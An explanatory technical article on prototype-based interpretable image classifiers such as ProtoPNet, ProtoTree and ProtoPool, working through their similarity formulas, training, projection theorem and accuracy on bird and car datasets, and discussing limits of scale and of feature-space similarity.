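# Prototype-based explanations of neural network predictions: the limits set by scale and by learned similarity

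## What a prototype explanation is

A prototype-based classifier is a neural network that classifies each input by comparing it with stored examples from its training data. The comparisons also serve as the explanation. Given a photograph of a bird, such a network can return the label "sparrow" together with the training pictures it scored as most similar to the photograph. Researchers call this format "this looks like that".

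### Distance in feature space

A classifier is any program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In an image classifier, most of the computation happens in the backbone, a stack of neural network layers that turns pixels into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training adjusts the backbone until images of the same class tend to get similar vectors. The numbers in a vector can serve as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in what is called the feature space (many papers call it latent space). The input space is the space of the original data, which for an image means its pixels.

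This example uses feature vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain dozens or hundreds. Suppose a backbone maps a typical sparrow photograph to (1, 1) and a typical gull photograph to (4, 2), and the network stores both points. If the backbone maps a new photograph to (2, 2), its squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 from the sparrow point and 2² + 0² = 4 from the gull point, so the network classifies it as a sparrow. The network can convert these squared distances to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the negative of each one and divides each result by their total. That gives 88% for sparrow and 12% for gull. The explanation consists of the two stored photographs and the two distances.

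Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure how similar two images look. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of black and white zebra stripes. If the stripes shift sideways by one stripe width, every pixel flips between black and white, so a plain gray rectangle is only half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are. Distances between feature vectors come closer to human judgment. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports that when a network's features work well for recognizing what a picture contains, the distance between them also predicts which pictures people find similar. The test used distorted and computer-processed images and did not ask whether, for example, one bird's wing looks like another's, but the result is a reasonable starting point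 for the method.

The sparrow example leaves out within-class variation, how much members of the same class differ from each other. Sparrows in flight might be at (0, 4) and sparrows seen from the front at (2, 0), so a single stored point would represent the class badly. The example also has only two classes, so between-class separation, the distance between different classes in feature space, is large. If a tern prototype is added at (3, 2), the model classifies the photograph at (2, 2) as a tern with a probability of 71%, even though the photograph and the sparrow and gull points have not moved.

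Another problem is the semantic gap, the mismatch between closeness in feature space and the similarity a person sees between inputs. Suppose one of the two numbers mostly tracks the color of the background. A gull standing on brown mud could then be very close to the stored sparrow in feature space. The distance would be computed correctly, but a reader might see no resemblance between the two images, or might see one that had no effect on the result. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) describes this problem in prototype networks, calls it the semantic gap, and induces it with crafted noise and JPEG compression.

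### From case-based reasoning to a network with a decoder

A prototype is a point in feature space that the network stores and compares with new inputs. It corresponds to a training example or to part of one. The idea is older than deep learning. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) treats the nearest-neighbor classifier, which keeps every training example and compares raw inputs directly, as prototype learning with no limit on the number of prototypes. Keeping fewer is useful because, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, searching a whole training set is slow, and the nearest neighbor may be an atypical member of its class and so a poor explanation.

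Both techniques belong to case-based reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem from the known solutions of similar old ones. It was inspired by studies of how people decide. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cite research on experienced fire officers, who match a new situation to a typical case in which some course of action usually works. The paper's statistical model sorted data into clusters and described each cluster by one real observation and the features that mattered for that cluster. In an experiment, people who saw those descriptions did significantly better on a task that required understanding the clusters than people who saw the output of a standard method, which describes a cluster by probability distributions. This suggests that examples can help, but the model worked directly on the features of the data, with no neural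 network processing them first.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, put a neural network there. (They published the paper in April 2018, and the literature usually dates the network to that year.) They tested it mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. An encoder, which serves as the backbone, compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 40 numbers. A prototype layer holds 15 points in the same 40-dimensional space and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each. A table of learned weights turns the 15 distances into a score for each of the ten digits. If there is one prototype per class, and each class score is minus the distance to its own prototype, the network reduces to the nearest-point rule of the sparrow example.

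The network also has a decoder, which runs the other way and turns 40 numbers back into a picture. Since a prototype has the same form as an encoded image, the decoder can draw it. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the classification error;
- the reconstruction error, which is the squared pixel difference between each image and the decoder's copy of it;
- the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded training image;
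- the average squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype.

The last two loss terms keep the prototypes readable. When Li and colleagues trained on computer-rendered cars without the distance from prototypes to training images, the decoded prototypes did not look like real pictures. Without the distance from training images to prototypes, some prototypes came out nearly alike and the set no longer covered the data.

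None of this lowered accuracy much. The network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. In identifying the viewing angle of the cars, it scored 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for a version without the prototype layer and decoder. For one handwritten 6, the three closest prototypes were the three that looked like sixes, and one was much closer than the other two. These three differed in the angle and position of the loop, so the prototypes had captured some of the variation within the class.

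One of the 15 prototypes looked like a 2, but its weights tied it more strongly to 7 and 8. A reader who saw the drawing without the weight table would misunderstand what the prototype did. The decoded pictures of clothing may also mislead. The garments had lost their stripes and collars, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the network relied on outlines, but a decoder that blurs fine detail would produce the same pictures.

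Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder does not produce realistic prototype images for natural photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already given the likely cause. A feature vector does not record exactly where every feather or blade of grass lies, so a decoder trained to minimize squared pixel error, as this one is, does best by averaging all the likely positions, which produces a blur. This is less of a problem for a centered digit of a few strokes because there is much less to average.

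Later attempts had the same problem. The prototypes that *AutoProtoNet* (2022) decoded from small natural photographs were generally too blurry for a person to judge whether the model had learned the class, which the paper attributes partly to the images' low resolution. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) used a more elaborate decoder and reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, compared with 83.9% for the same encoder without prototypes. Its decoded prototypes were still blurred, more so than on simpler images, so high accuracy evidently does not guarantee a legible prototype. Gautam and colleagues defend the blur as a sign that each prototype captures the true average of a subset of its class, but they concede that such explanations can only be as good as the decoder.

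### Parts instead of whole images

Most later work avoids this problem by dropping the decoder and showing a piece of a real training image. It also compares parts of images, because comparing whole images is often inappropriate. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a recipe for strawberry cheesecake, whose topping resembles part of a strawberry pancake recipe while the rest resembles a plain cheesecake recipe. A part-prototype represents part of an image, such as a bird's head, and lets the network match different parts of one image to different training images.

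For this, the backbone has to produce a grid of feature vectors, called patches, one for each region of the image. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The network compares every patch with every prototype and gives each pair a similarity score, which is high when the two lie close together. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score in the image. It then multiplies these scores by class weights, typically around 1 for the prototype's own class and below 0 for the others, and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced, set this pattern using the straight-line distance between vectors, and many of its successors use the angle between them instead.

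### Explanations inside and outside the computation

Most methods of explaining a neural network are post-hoc, meaning they fit an explanation to a finished model. Activation maximization, for example, searches for an input that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Li and colleagues object that the raw results tend to be gray and unreadable, so researchers add constraints to make them look natural, and the final image then reflects those constraints as well as the network's computation. They also note that it may be easy to construct several convincing but contradictory explanations of one decision, none of them correct. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for building interpretable models instead, and gives the example of a part-prototype network that is roughly as accurate as the network it came from.

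In such a network, the explanation is part of the computation, because the similarity scores that a reader sees are the numbers that produced the label. This is an advantage over an explanation constructed after the prediction. But the explanation covers only the steps after the backbone and doesn't show why the backbone put the photograph at (2, 2). Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may be unable to follow the path from pixels to features, but they write that the person may still be able to verify by eye that the network has extracted a particular feature. The case for prototypes depends heavily on this visual check, which could fail because of the semantic gap.

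A prototype explanation is not necessarily part of the computation that produces the prediction. *OPAL* (2026) describes a separate line of work that fits prototypes to a classifier with frozen weights. One such method, EPIC, rearranges the final-layer features with a reversible transformation and leaves the original predictions unchanged.

### Where the method is in use

The fullest count comes from *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025, updated in 2026). They started with the 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite ProtoPNet and kept the 53 that dealt with such models and had appeared at leading venues. Of these, 42 work with images, four with sequences, two with text, and one each with graphs, sound, video, paired images and text, and mixed data types. The selection misses papers at smaller venues and any that do not cite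 ProtoPNet, so it is a better guide to proportions than to totals. Applications are concentrated in fields that value interpretability, such as medicine and finance. For example, one network for detecting bone fractures learned prototypes that match the fracture types doctors use. Still, Elhadri and colleagues find that part-prototype models are not widely adopted, and the yearly number of papers in their collection fell after 2023.

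They sort the open problems into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prototypes | Too many or redundant prototypes; prototypes without a clear meaning; matches that do not look alike to people |
| Methodology | Training in several delicate stages; different prototypes from one training run to the next; no agreed way to evaluate explanations |
| Generalization | Little work beyond telling apart similar-looking classes in images; only preliminary work on models that keep learning |
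| Safety and use in practice | Biased training data; reliance on accidental cues; few usable interfaces |

A network for skin lesions learned a prototype for an accidental cue, the colored patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looked at that prototype could see the problem, which is a point in the method's favor. For the safety group as a whole, however, the survey found no remedy in the papers it collected.

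Two of these difficulties are fundamental to the method. The first is scale. A handful of prototypes can explain a classifier of the ten digits, but it is less clear that the explanations stay short and keep their meaning when a network has a thousand classes, or learns new classes after the old ones. The second is that similarity in the network is based on a distance between vectors, while a reader takes "similar" to mean that two things look alike.

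## ProtoPNet on 200 bird species: from image to explanation

Both difficulties already arise in ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network that most later work modifies. Chen and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2019 and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. The collection has a fixed split of 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*), which gives about 30 training images per species. Chen and colleagues cropped every photograph to a box around the bird and trained the network with species names but no labels for heads, wings or other parts.

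### One photograph through the network

ProtoPNet first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a backbone. Chen and colleagues tried six standard backbones, all already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. Two small added layers then output a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Each patch is a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and the second of these layers keeps every number between 0 and 1. When the grid is laid over the image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

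ProtoPNet stores 10 prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and this total grows in step with the number of classes. A prototype is one vector of the same length as a patch. The network computes the squared distance d² between each of the 49 patches and each of the 2,000 prototypes, which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph. It turns each distance into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

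The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when a patch and a prototype coincide. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2. The score falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01, 2.4 at 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 10. Small differences between close matches therefore change the score a lot, while differences between distant patches hardly matter. The score never reaches zero, so even a bad match adds something to a class's total.

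The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map. The network uses only the highest score, regardless of its location, so a head prototype's match on the bird's tail counts as much as an equally strong match on its head.

The paper's own example is a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. In it, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. Solving the formula for the distance gives

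d² = (1 − ε·eˢ) / (eˢ − 1), where s is the score.

With ε = 0.0001, the two scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. The squared distances differ by a factor of sixteen but the scores by a factor of less than three, so a reader who judges the matches by score alone will underestimate how much closer one is than the other. Both distances are still small. If the vectors have 128 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch and the prototype typically differ by about 0.012 in each number for the closer match and about 0.05 for the other. The network therefore tells these two sparrow heads apart by small differences in feature space.

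The weighted sum of the 2,000 scores was 27.895 for the clay-colored sparrow and between 4.7 and 5.7 for the four other species in the paper's diagram, including the cardinal and the black-footed albatross.

### Reading the woodpecker explanation

Chen and colleagues give a fuller explanation for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Each row shows the photograph with a box around the matching region, the prototype, the training image that the prototype comes from, and the activation map. At the end of the row, the similarity score is multiplied by the prototype's weight for that species. The best match is between the bird's head and a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and the next best is between the bird's wing and a wing prototype. The paper also shows the same kind of evidence for the red-cockaded woodpecker, which is the wrong answer.

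| Prototype | Score | Class weight | Points | Squared distance if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 | 0.0014 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 | 0.012 |
| Red-bellied, next shown | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 | 0.021 |
| Red-cockaded, first shown | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 | 0.094 |
| Red-cockaded, next shown | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 | 0.14 |
| Red-cockaded, next shown | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 | 0.17 |

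The totals are 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded. A reader can check every multiplication and judge whether the boxed head resembles the prototype. This is an advantage over a heat map, which marks a region without showing what the network compared it with.

The printed rows are only part of the explanation. The three red-bellied rows supply 16.9 of the 32.7 points, so almost half of the total comes from rows the figure leaves out. The red-cockaded total is also surprisingly high for a class with no close match among the rows shown. Because every score is positive, ten mediocre matches add up, and a total means little until it is compared with the totals of the other species.

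The score of 6.499 is also hard to interpret because, as Elhadri and colleagues point out, it remains unclear whether such a score represents color, shape or both. The head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a red crown and a long straight bill, and the explanation would look the same if only one of these had contributed to the score.

### How training shapes the feature space

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which can be repeated. Gradient descent first adjusts the backbone, the extra layers and the prototypes while the class weights stay fixed. Projection then moves each prototype onto a real training patch. The last stage adjusts only the class weights.

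The first stage minimizes the classification error plus a weighted sum of a cluster cost and a separation cost:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², with p taken from the prototypes of image i's own species

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², with p taken from the prototypes of all other species

Here n is the number of training images, z runs over the 49 patches of image i, and ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype. For each image, each cost depends only on the closest pair of patch and prototype. The cluster cost falls when that pair gets closer. The separation cost has a minus sign, so it falls when the closest prototype of a wrong species moves away.

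*Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) For Explainable Image Classification Via Prototypes* (2024) gives an example of how selective the cluster cost is. Suppose the squared distances between an image's patches and the prototypes of its species are 0.010, 0.020, 0.040, 0.018 and 0.030. The cluster cost uses only the smallest, 0.010. EPPNet instead averages several of the smallest distances, which pulls more than one part of the image toward a prototype. Averaging the three smallest distances here gives 0.016.

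An image needs only one patch near one prototype of its species, so a bird in flight can satisfy the cost through a wing prototype and a bird seen from the front through a head prototype. Images of the same species therefore do not have to shrink to a single point. But neither formula contains a term that makes the ten prototypes of a species differ from each other, although *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) describes the aim of these networks as a set of prototypes that each represent a distinguishable part of the object. Among the examples that Chen and colleagues chose to print, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads.

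The separation cost pushes prototypes away from image patches of other species, and the fixed class weights reinforce this. During the first stage, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. If a patch of a sparrow photograph lies too close to a gull prototype, the sparrow total drops and the classification error rises. Both the cost and the weights therefore favor prototypes of features that only one species has. A prototype of a feature common to many species, such as a plain brown wing, would lie close to patches from the wrong species and repeatedly incur the separation cost.

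Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, observe that the separation cost has the side effect of pushing prototypes as far as possible from the boundary between classes. They call these trivial prototypes and add a second set as close to the boundary as possible. A prototype far from the boundary shows a clear, easily recognized example of its species, but it may not do much to explain why the network assigned a borderline photograph to one species rather than another.

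Chen and colleagues checked the learned space by looking at the image patches nearest to a prototype. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They report that the nearest patches generally show the same feature and mostly come from the prototype's own species. Prototypes whose neighbors came from a mixture of species usually showed background, and an automatic pruning step can remove them. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few published examples and the judgment of the people who built the network.

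In the appendix to *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favorable result. They retrained ProtoPNet many times and, at the first projection, compared the prototypes' similarity to images of their own species with their similarity to images of other species. A ratio above 1 would mean that the first stage had separated the classes. The ratio was frequently between 0.5 and 0.7 with the original straight-line distance, and close to 1 with a similarity based on the angle between vectors. The test is hard because, in a network with 2,000 prototypes, the best wrong match comes from 1,990 candidates and the best right match from only 10. Still, the clusters that the two loss terms are supposed to produce were often absent when the network had to tie its prototypes to real images.

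### Projection and the displayed rectangle

At the end of the first stage, a prototype is a vector that gradient descent has adjusted freely, so it doesn't correspond to any photograph. Li and colleagues' method would use a decoder to turn it into an image. ProtoPNet instead replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of the same species. Each species has about 30 training images with 49 patches each, which gives roughly 1,470 candidates. After this projection, the prototype is identical to the patch vector, so the image the patch came from gets the maximum score of 9.2.

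If training returns to the first stage, the backbone and its patch vectors change, so the prototypes no longer match their source images, as Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) explain in *This Looks Better than That*. The prototypes must therefore be projected again before training ends.

Several prototypes can also end up with the same patch. Moffett and colleagues found that this happens often and that earlier papers had not documented it well. In their most accurate ProtoPNets with straight-line distance on the cropped bird photographs, 48% to 76% of the prototypes remained distinct, depending on the backbone. At those rates, a network that starts with 2,000 prototypes would end with roughly 960 to 1,500 distinct ones.

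To show which part of a training image a prototype stands for, Chen and colleagues run that image through the trained network and enlarge the prototype's activation map by interpolation from 7 by 7 to the full 224 by 224 pixels. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value is at or above the enlarged map's 95th percentile.

The top 5% of the pixels is about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half grid cells, so the rectangle is always larger than the single patch that the network compared. If the high values lie in two separate places, the rectangle covers both and whatever is between them. Because the threshold is relative to each map, a map of uniformly low scores would still produce a rectangle, and its size would not show that the match was poor. The rectangle may also mislead because, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), these models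 respond to the entire image and not to the part shown.

### Setting the class weights

The last stage revises the table of class weights. With 200 species and 2,000 prototypes, the table has 400,000 entries, of which 398,000 connect a prototype to a species other than its own. These 398,000 entries start at −0.5. Chen and colleagues minimize the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of these weights, and the penalty drives most of them to nearly zero.

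The last training stage pushes the negative weights between each species and other species' prototypes toward zero to make the explanation easier to follow. A negative weight amounts to reasoning that a bird must be a sparrow because it does not look like a gull, and a reader would have to examine the prototypes of 199 other species to follow such an argument. With those weights near zero, a species' total depends almost entirely on its own ten prototypes. The backbone and the prototypes stay fixed in this stage, so the problem is convex and the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The stage also raises accuracy.

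### What the projection theorem protects

Projection moves all 2,000 prototypes at once, and each move changes the scores. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about how much damage this can do. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. If each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from the image's nearest patch, the total for the correct species can fall by at most a fixed amount Δ, and the total for any other species can rise by at most Δ. The prediction therefore survives if the correct species leads by at least 2Δ. The amount is

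Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. With m = 10 and δ = 0.5, Δ is 10 · log 2.25, or about 8.1, so the top two species must be about 16.2 points apart.

The permitted moves are small. At δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22% of its distance from the nearest patch, and that distance may not exceed 0.71. A prototype of a wrong species may move by at most 18% of its distance, minus 0.01 if ε is 0.0001. If the distances calculated above for the two sparrow heads had been the same before projection, the clay-colored prototype could have moved by at most 0.03 and the Brewer's by at most 0.09. A closer prototype can move less because the similarity score is steepest near zero distance.

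The theorem also assumes that the image patch nearest to each prototype remains the nearest, that every class has the same number of prototypes, and that the class weights are 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for other species. The last condition does not hold at the first projection, when the weights for other species are still −0.5.

The bound is also loose. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is largest at δ = 0.5 and approaches 2 at either end of the range, so the required lead never drops below about 13.9 points, however little the prototypes move. The woodpecker's lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker is 15.85 points, which softmax converts into odds of more than seven million to one, yet it falls just short of the 16.2 points required at δ = 0.5. (The comparison is rough, because those totals come from a finished network with weights slightly above 1.) Many predictions outside the guarantee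 presumably survive projection anyway. Willard and colleagues report that projection can reduce accuracy early in training and that the effect settles down later, so they stop training only after three projections in a row have brought no improvement.

The larger limitation is that the theorem covers only distances in feature space and class totals, not what a person sees. Projection could move a prototype a tiny distance onto a patch that looks quite different from the photographs it used to match. The prediction would stay the same, but the explanation would become puzzling. Chen and colleagues write that a small distance means the image contains a patch with a concept similar to the prototype's, and they support this with examples of heads and wings. But this is an assumption about the backbone that the theorem does not prove.

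Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the same birds and found that a prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird, scored high with a patch from a species of a different color. When they altered the image and measured how the score changed, texture, contrast and shape mattered but hue did not, which suggests that the network was responding to the dotted pattern. A reader could not have learned this from the two pictures alone, and might have expected the network to respond to green.

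### Accuracy in 2019 and since

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the plain version of each backbone, trained on the same cropped photographs. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
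| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with the two VGG backbones ProtoPNet was more accurate than the plain network. The drop tended to be largest for the most accurate plain networks. On photographs of 196 car models, the gap was at most 3 points.

Adding the class totals of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time that used cropped images. The explanation keeps the same form but uses three times as many prototypes. On full photographs, three single networks scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, 4 to 6 points lower than the same backbones scored on cropped images. Combining the three raised accuracy to 80.8%.

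Later models have passed these figures. With the same ResNet-34 backbone on cropped photographs, Wang and colleagues reached 83.5% in 2023, compared with 79.2% for the original ProtoPNet and 82.3% for the plain network. In 2024, Willard and colleagues reached 87.0% on full photographs with a ProtoPNet. Their only changes were to compare angles instead of distances and to tune the training settings systematically. They picked the model that did best on the test images, so the figure is comparable with those in earlier papers that set no separate images aside for this choice. When they used separate images to choose the model, it scored 86.4%. In 2026, Moffett and colleagues retrained the design of Wang and colleagues with the angle-based similarity and reached 87.4%, again choosing the model on the test images.

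The prototypes account for only part of this progress. The models that scored above 86% used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species, while the 2019 backbones were pretrained on the general photographs of ImageNet. Moffett and colleagues used the iNaturalist backbone with careful tuning and scored 84.5% on full photographs even with the original straight-line distance, almost 9 points more than the best single network of 2019.

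## Sharing prototypes between classes, and how many an explanation needs

With 10 prototypes per class, ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and 400,000 class weights for 200 bird species. For 1,000 classes, it would have 10,000 prototypes and 10 million weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of classes.

A computer can easily process 10 million weights, but a person checking the whole model has to look at every prototype. At ten seconds each, this takes about five and a half hours for 2,000 prototypes and about 28 hours for 10,000. A single prediction is easier to follow, but the predicted species' ten prototypes do not show why the other 199 species scored lower.

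### Why classes store the same part twice

Many prototypes are redundant because related species share parts. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which are both mainly yellow. ProtoPNet has to store a separate prototype of yellow feathers for each species.

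Training also makes the duplicates hard to find, because the separation cost can push two prototypes that show the same part far apart in feature space. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which both prototypes show a bright belly with grayish wings.

ProtoPNet's pruning step is meant to remove background prototypes, but when Rymarczyk and colleagues inspected the deleted prototypes, about 30% showed significant parts of the object. The step deletes prototypes whose nearest patches come from a mixture of species, which happens with parts that species share as well as with patches of sky.

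Three designs that appeared at conferences in 2021 and 2022 let classes share prototypes instead.

### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and shrinks it in steps. Each step has four parts:

1. For every training image, record the highest score of each prototype.
2. For every pair of prototypes, take the difference between their two scores on each image, square it, and add up the squares. A small sum means that the two respond alike.
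3. In the pairs with the smallest sums, delete one prototype. Its class now uses the other one, which takes over the deleted prototype's weights.
4. Retrain the final layer for 25 iterations.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging prototypes until 400 remained gave 74.7% accuracy on CUB-200-2011. A pruned ProtoPNet with the same backbone and 1,655 prototypes scored 79.5%, about five points more. An ordinary ProtoPNet trained from the start with two prototypes per species, also 400 in all, scored 72.6%, so merging was only about two points better than starting with fewer prototypes.

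The rule for choosing pairs seems to agree with human judgment. Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time and asked which pair was more consistent. One pair had the most similar scores across the training images, and the other was the closest in feature space. Of 285 answers, 195 favored the pair with similar scores, 61 the pair close in feature space, and 29 were undecided. Distance in feature space seems to be a poor guide to whether two prototypes look alike, even in a network that classifies by distance.

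The paper also proves a theorem, similar to the one for projection, that merging two prototypes cannot change a prediction with a large enough lead. The theorem assumes that the prototypes are close together in feature space, so it doesn't cover the distant pairs that the method was designed to find.

Merging prototypes makes explanations harder to interpret because one picture now represents several. In one case, ProtoPShare merged 18 prototypes from 17 classes into a single prototype, which Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as a belly brighter than the wings. That description fits all 18 pictures, but the network does not provide it. Someone who saw only the remaining picture would have to guess which of its features the 17 species share.

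### Arranging prototypes in a decision tree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a tree of yes-or-no questions. Each branching point in the model, ProtoTree, holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch nearest to that prototype and measures the distance *d* between them. The image goes right, meaning the prototype is present, with probability e^(−d), and left with probability 1 − e^(−d).

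Suppose the distance is 0.2 at the first branching point and 1.5 at the next. The image goes right at the first with probability 82% and left at the second with probability 78%, so it follows this path with probability 64%. Each endpoint of the tree stores a probability for each species. The prediction is the average of these stored probabilities, weighted by the image's probability of reaching each endpoint.

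A tree nine levels deep has 512 endpoints and 511 prototypes. After training, most endpoints either give almost all their probability to one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. Nauta and colleagues remove the second kind, which leaves about 202 prototypes and an accuracy of 82.2%. They can then make the choice at each prototype definite by going right whenever the probability of doing so is above 50%, which corresponds to a distance below about 0.69. Accuracy hardly changes, at 82.1%, and a photograph passes through 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine.

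This explanation is much shorter, but some of its steps rely on a part being absent. In the paper's example, a bird is a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path could consist only of absences. A model might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species. The objection matters most for a bird outside the 200 species, because ruling out alternatives identifies a bird only if the list of alternatives is complete.

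Nauta and colleagues also report that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes less clear than those further down, probably because a single patch has to divide a large and varied group of species in two. Some prototypes show background, though a reader can at least see this mistake in the tree. For example, one tree separates the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the training photographs of terns mostly show sky or water.

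### Drawing on a shared pool

ProtoPool (Rymarczyk et al., 2021) keeps the weighted sum but draws the prototypes for every class from one shared pool of 202. Each class has ten slots. At the start of training, each slot assigns the same probability, about 0.005, to every prototype in the pool. The slot's score is the average of all 202 prototype scores, weighted by these probabilities.

Training adjusts the probabilities along with everything else. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the values that determine each slot's probabilities and then exaggerates the differences between them, more strongly as training goes on, until one prototype in each slot has a probability close to 1. A further loss term penalizes overlap between slots of the same class, because the slots would otherwise tend to select the same prototype. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, accuracy on the birds was 85.5%,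 but it fell to 82.4% without the overlap penalty, 80.3% without Gumbel-softmax and 65.1% without either.

ProtoPool also changes the score by subtracting a prototype's average score over the image from its highest score, so a prototype that matches every part of the image a little scores close to zero. In one printed example, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which leaves 5.58. The subtraction made almost no difference to accuracy, but 40 study participants rated the highlighted features 3.66 out of 5 for how much they stood out, compared with 2.85 for ProtoPool without the subtraction and 2.87 for ProtoTree.

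When two species share a prototype with equal weights, it adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which species scores higher. The paper's figure of the two warblers shows four shared prototypes of yellow feathers and three more for each species, mostly of heads and wings. Someone comparing the two species can ignore the four shared prototypes, whereas in ProtoPNet they would have to compare two separate sets of yellow patches.

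A shared prototype is harder to name, though. Nine car models, mostly luxury cars but also the Fiat 500, share one prototype. The researchers themselves labeled it "convex tailgate", and its picture shows only one car.

The following accuracies are for CUB-200-2011. The two backbones have separate columns because their pretraining differs.

| Model | Prototypes | ResNet-34, ImageNet | ResNet-50, iNaturalist |
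|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 1,655 | 79.5% | not reported |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | not reported |
| ProtoTree | 202 | not reported | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 85.5% |

ProtoPool matched ProtoPNet with about an eighth of the prototypes. ProtoTree's apparent lead over ProtoPNet may come from its backbone.

ProtoPool's accuracy stopped improving at about 200 prototypes, or one per class, for both the birds and the cars. If a dataset of 1,000 classes also needed one per class, the pool would have 1,000 prototypes, a tenth of what ProtoPNet would store. But the table of slot probabilities used during training, which has 404,000 entries for the birds, would grow to 10 million, as many as ProtoPNet's weights. Later models for 1,000 classes use a codebook, a single set of stored vectors shared by all classes.

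More recent tests are less favorable to sharing. *OPAL* (August 2026) compares these models on further datasets, using their official code. On 120 dog breeds, ProtoPNet scored 77.4%, ProtoPShare 74.1%, ProtoPool 71.7% and ProtoTree 58.9%. On 102 kinds of flowers, ProtoTree scored only 17.5%, while the other three scored above 90%. The settings may not have suited every model, but the bird results evidently don't always hold on other datasets.

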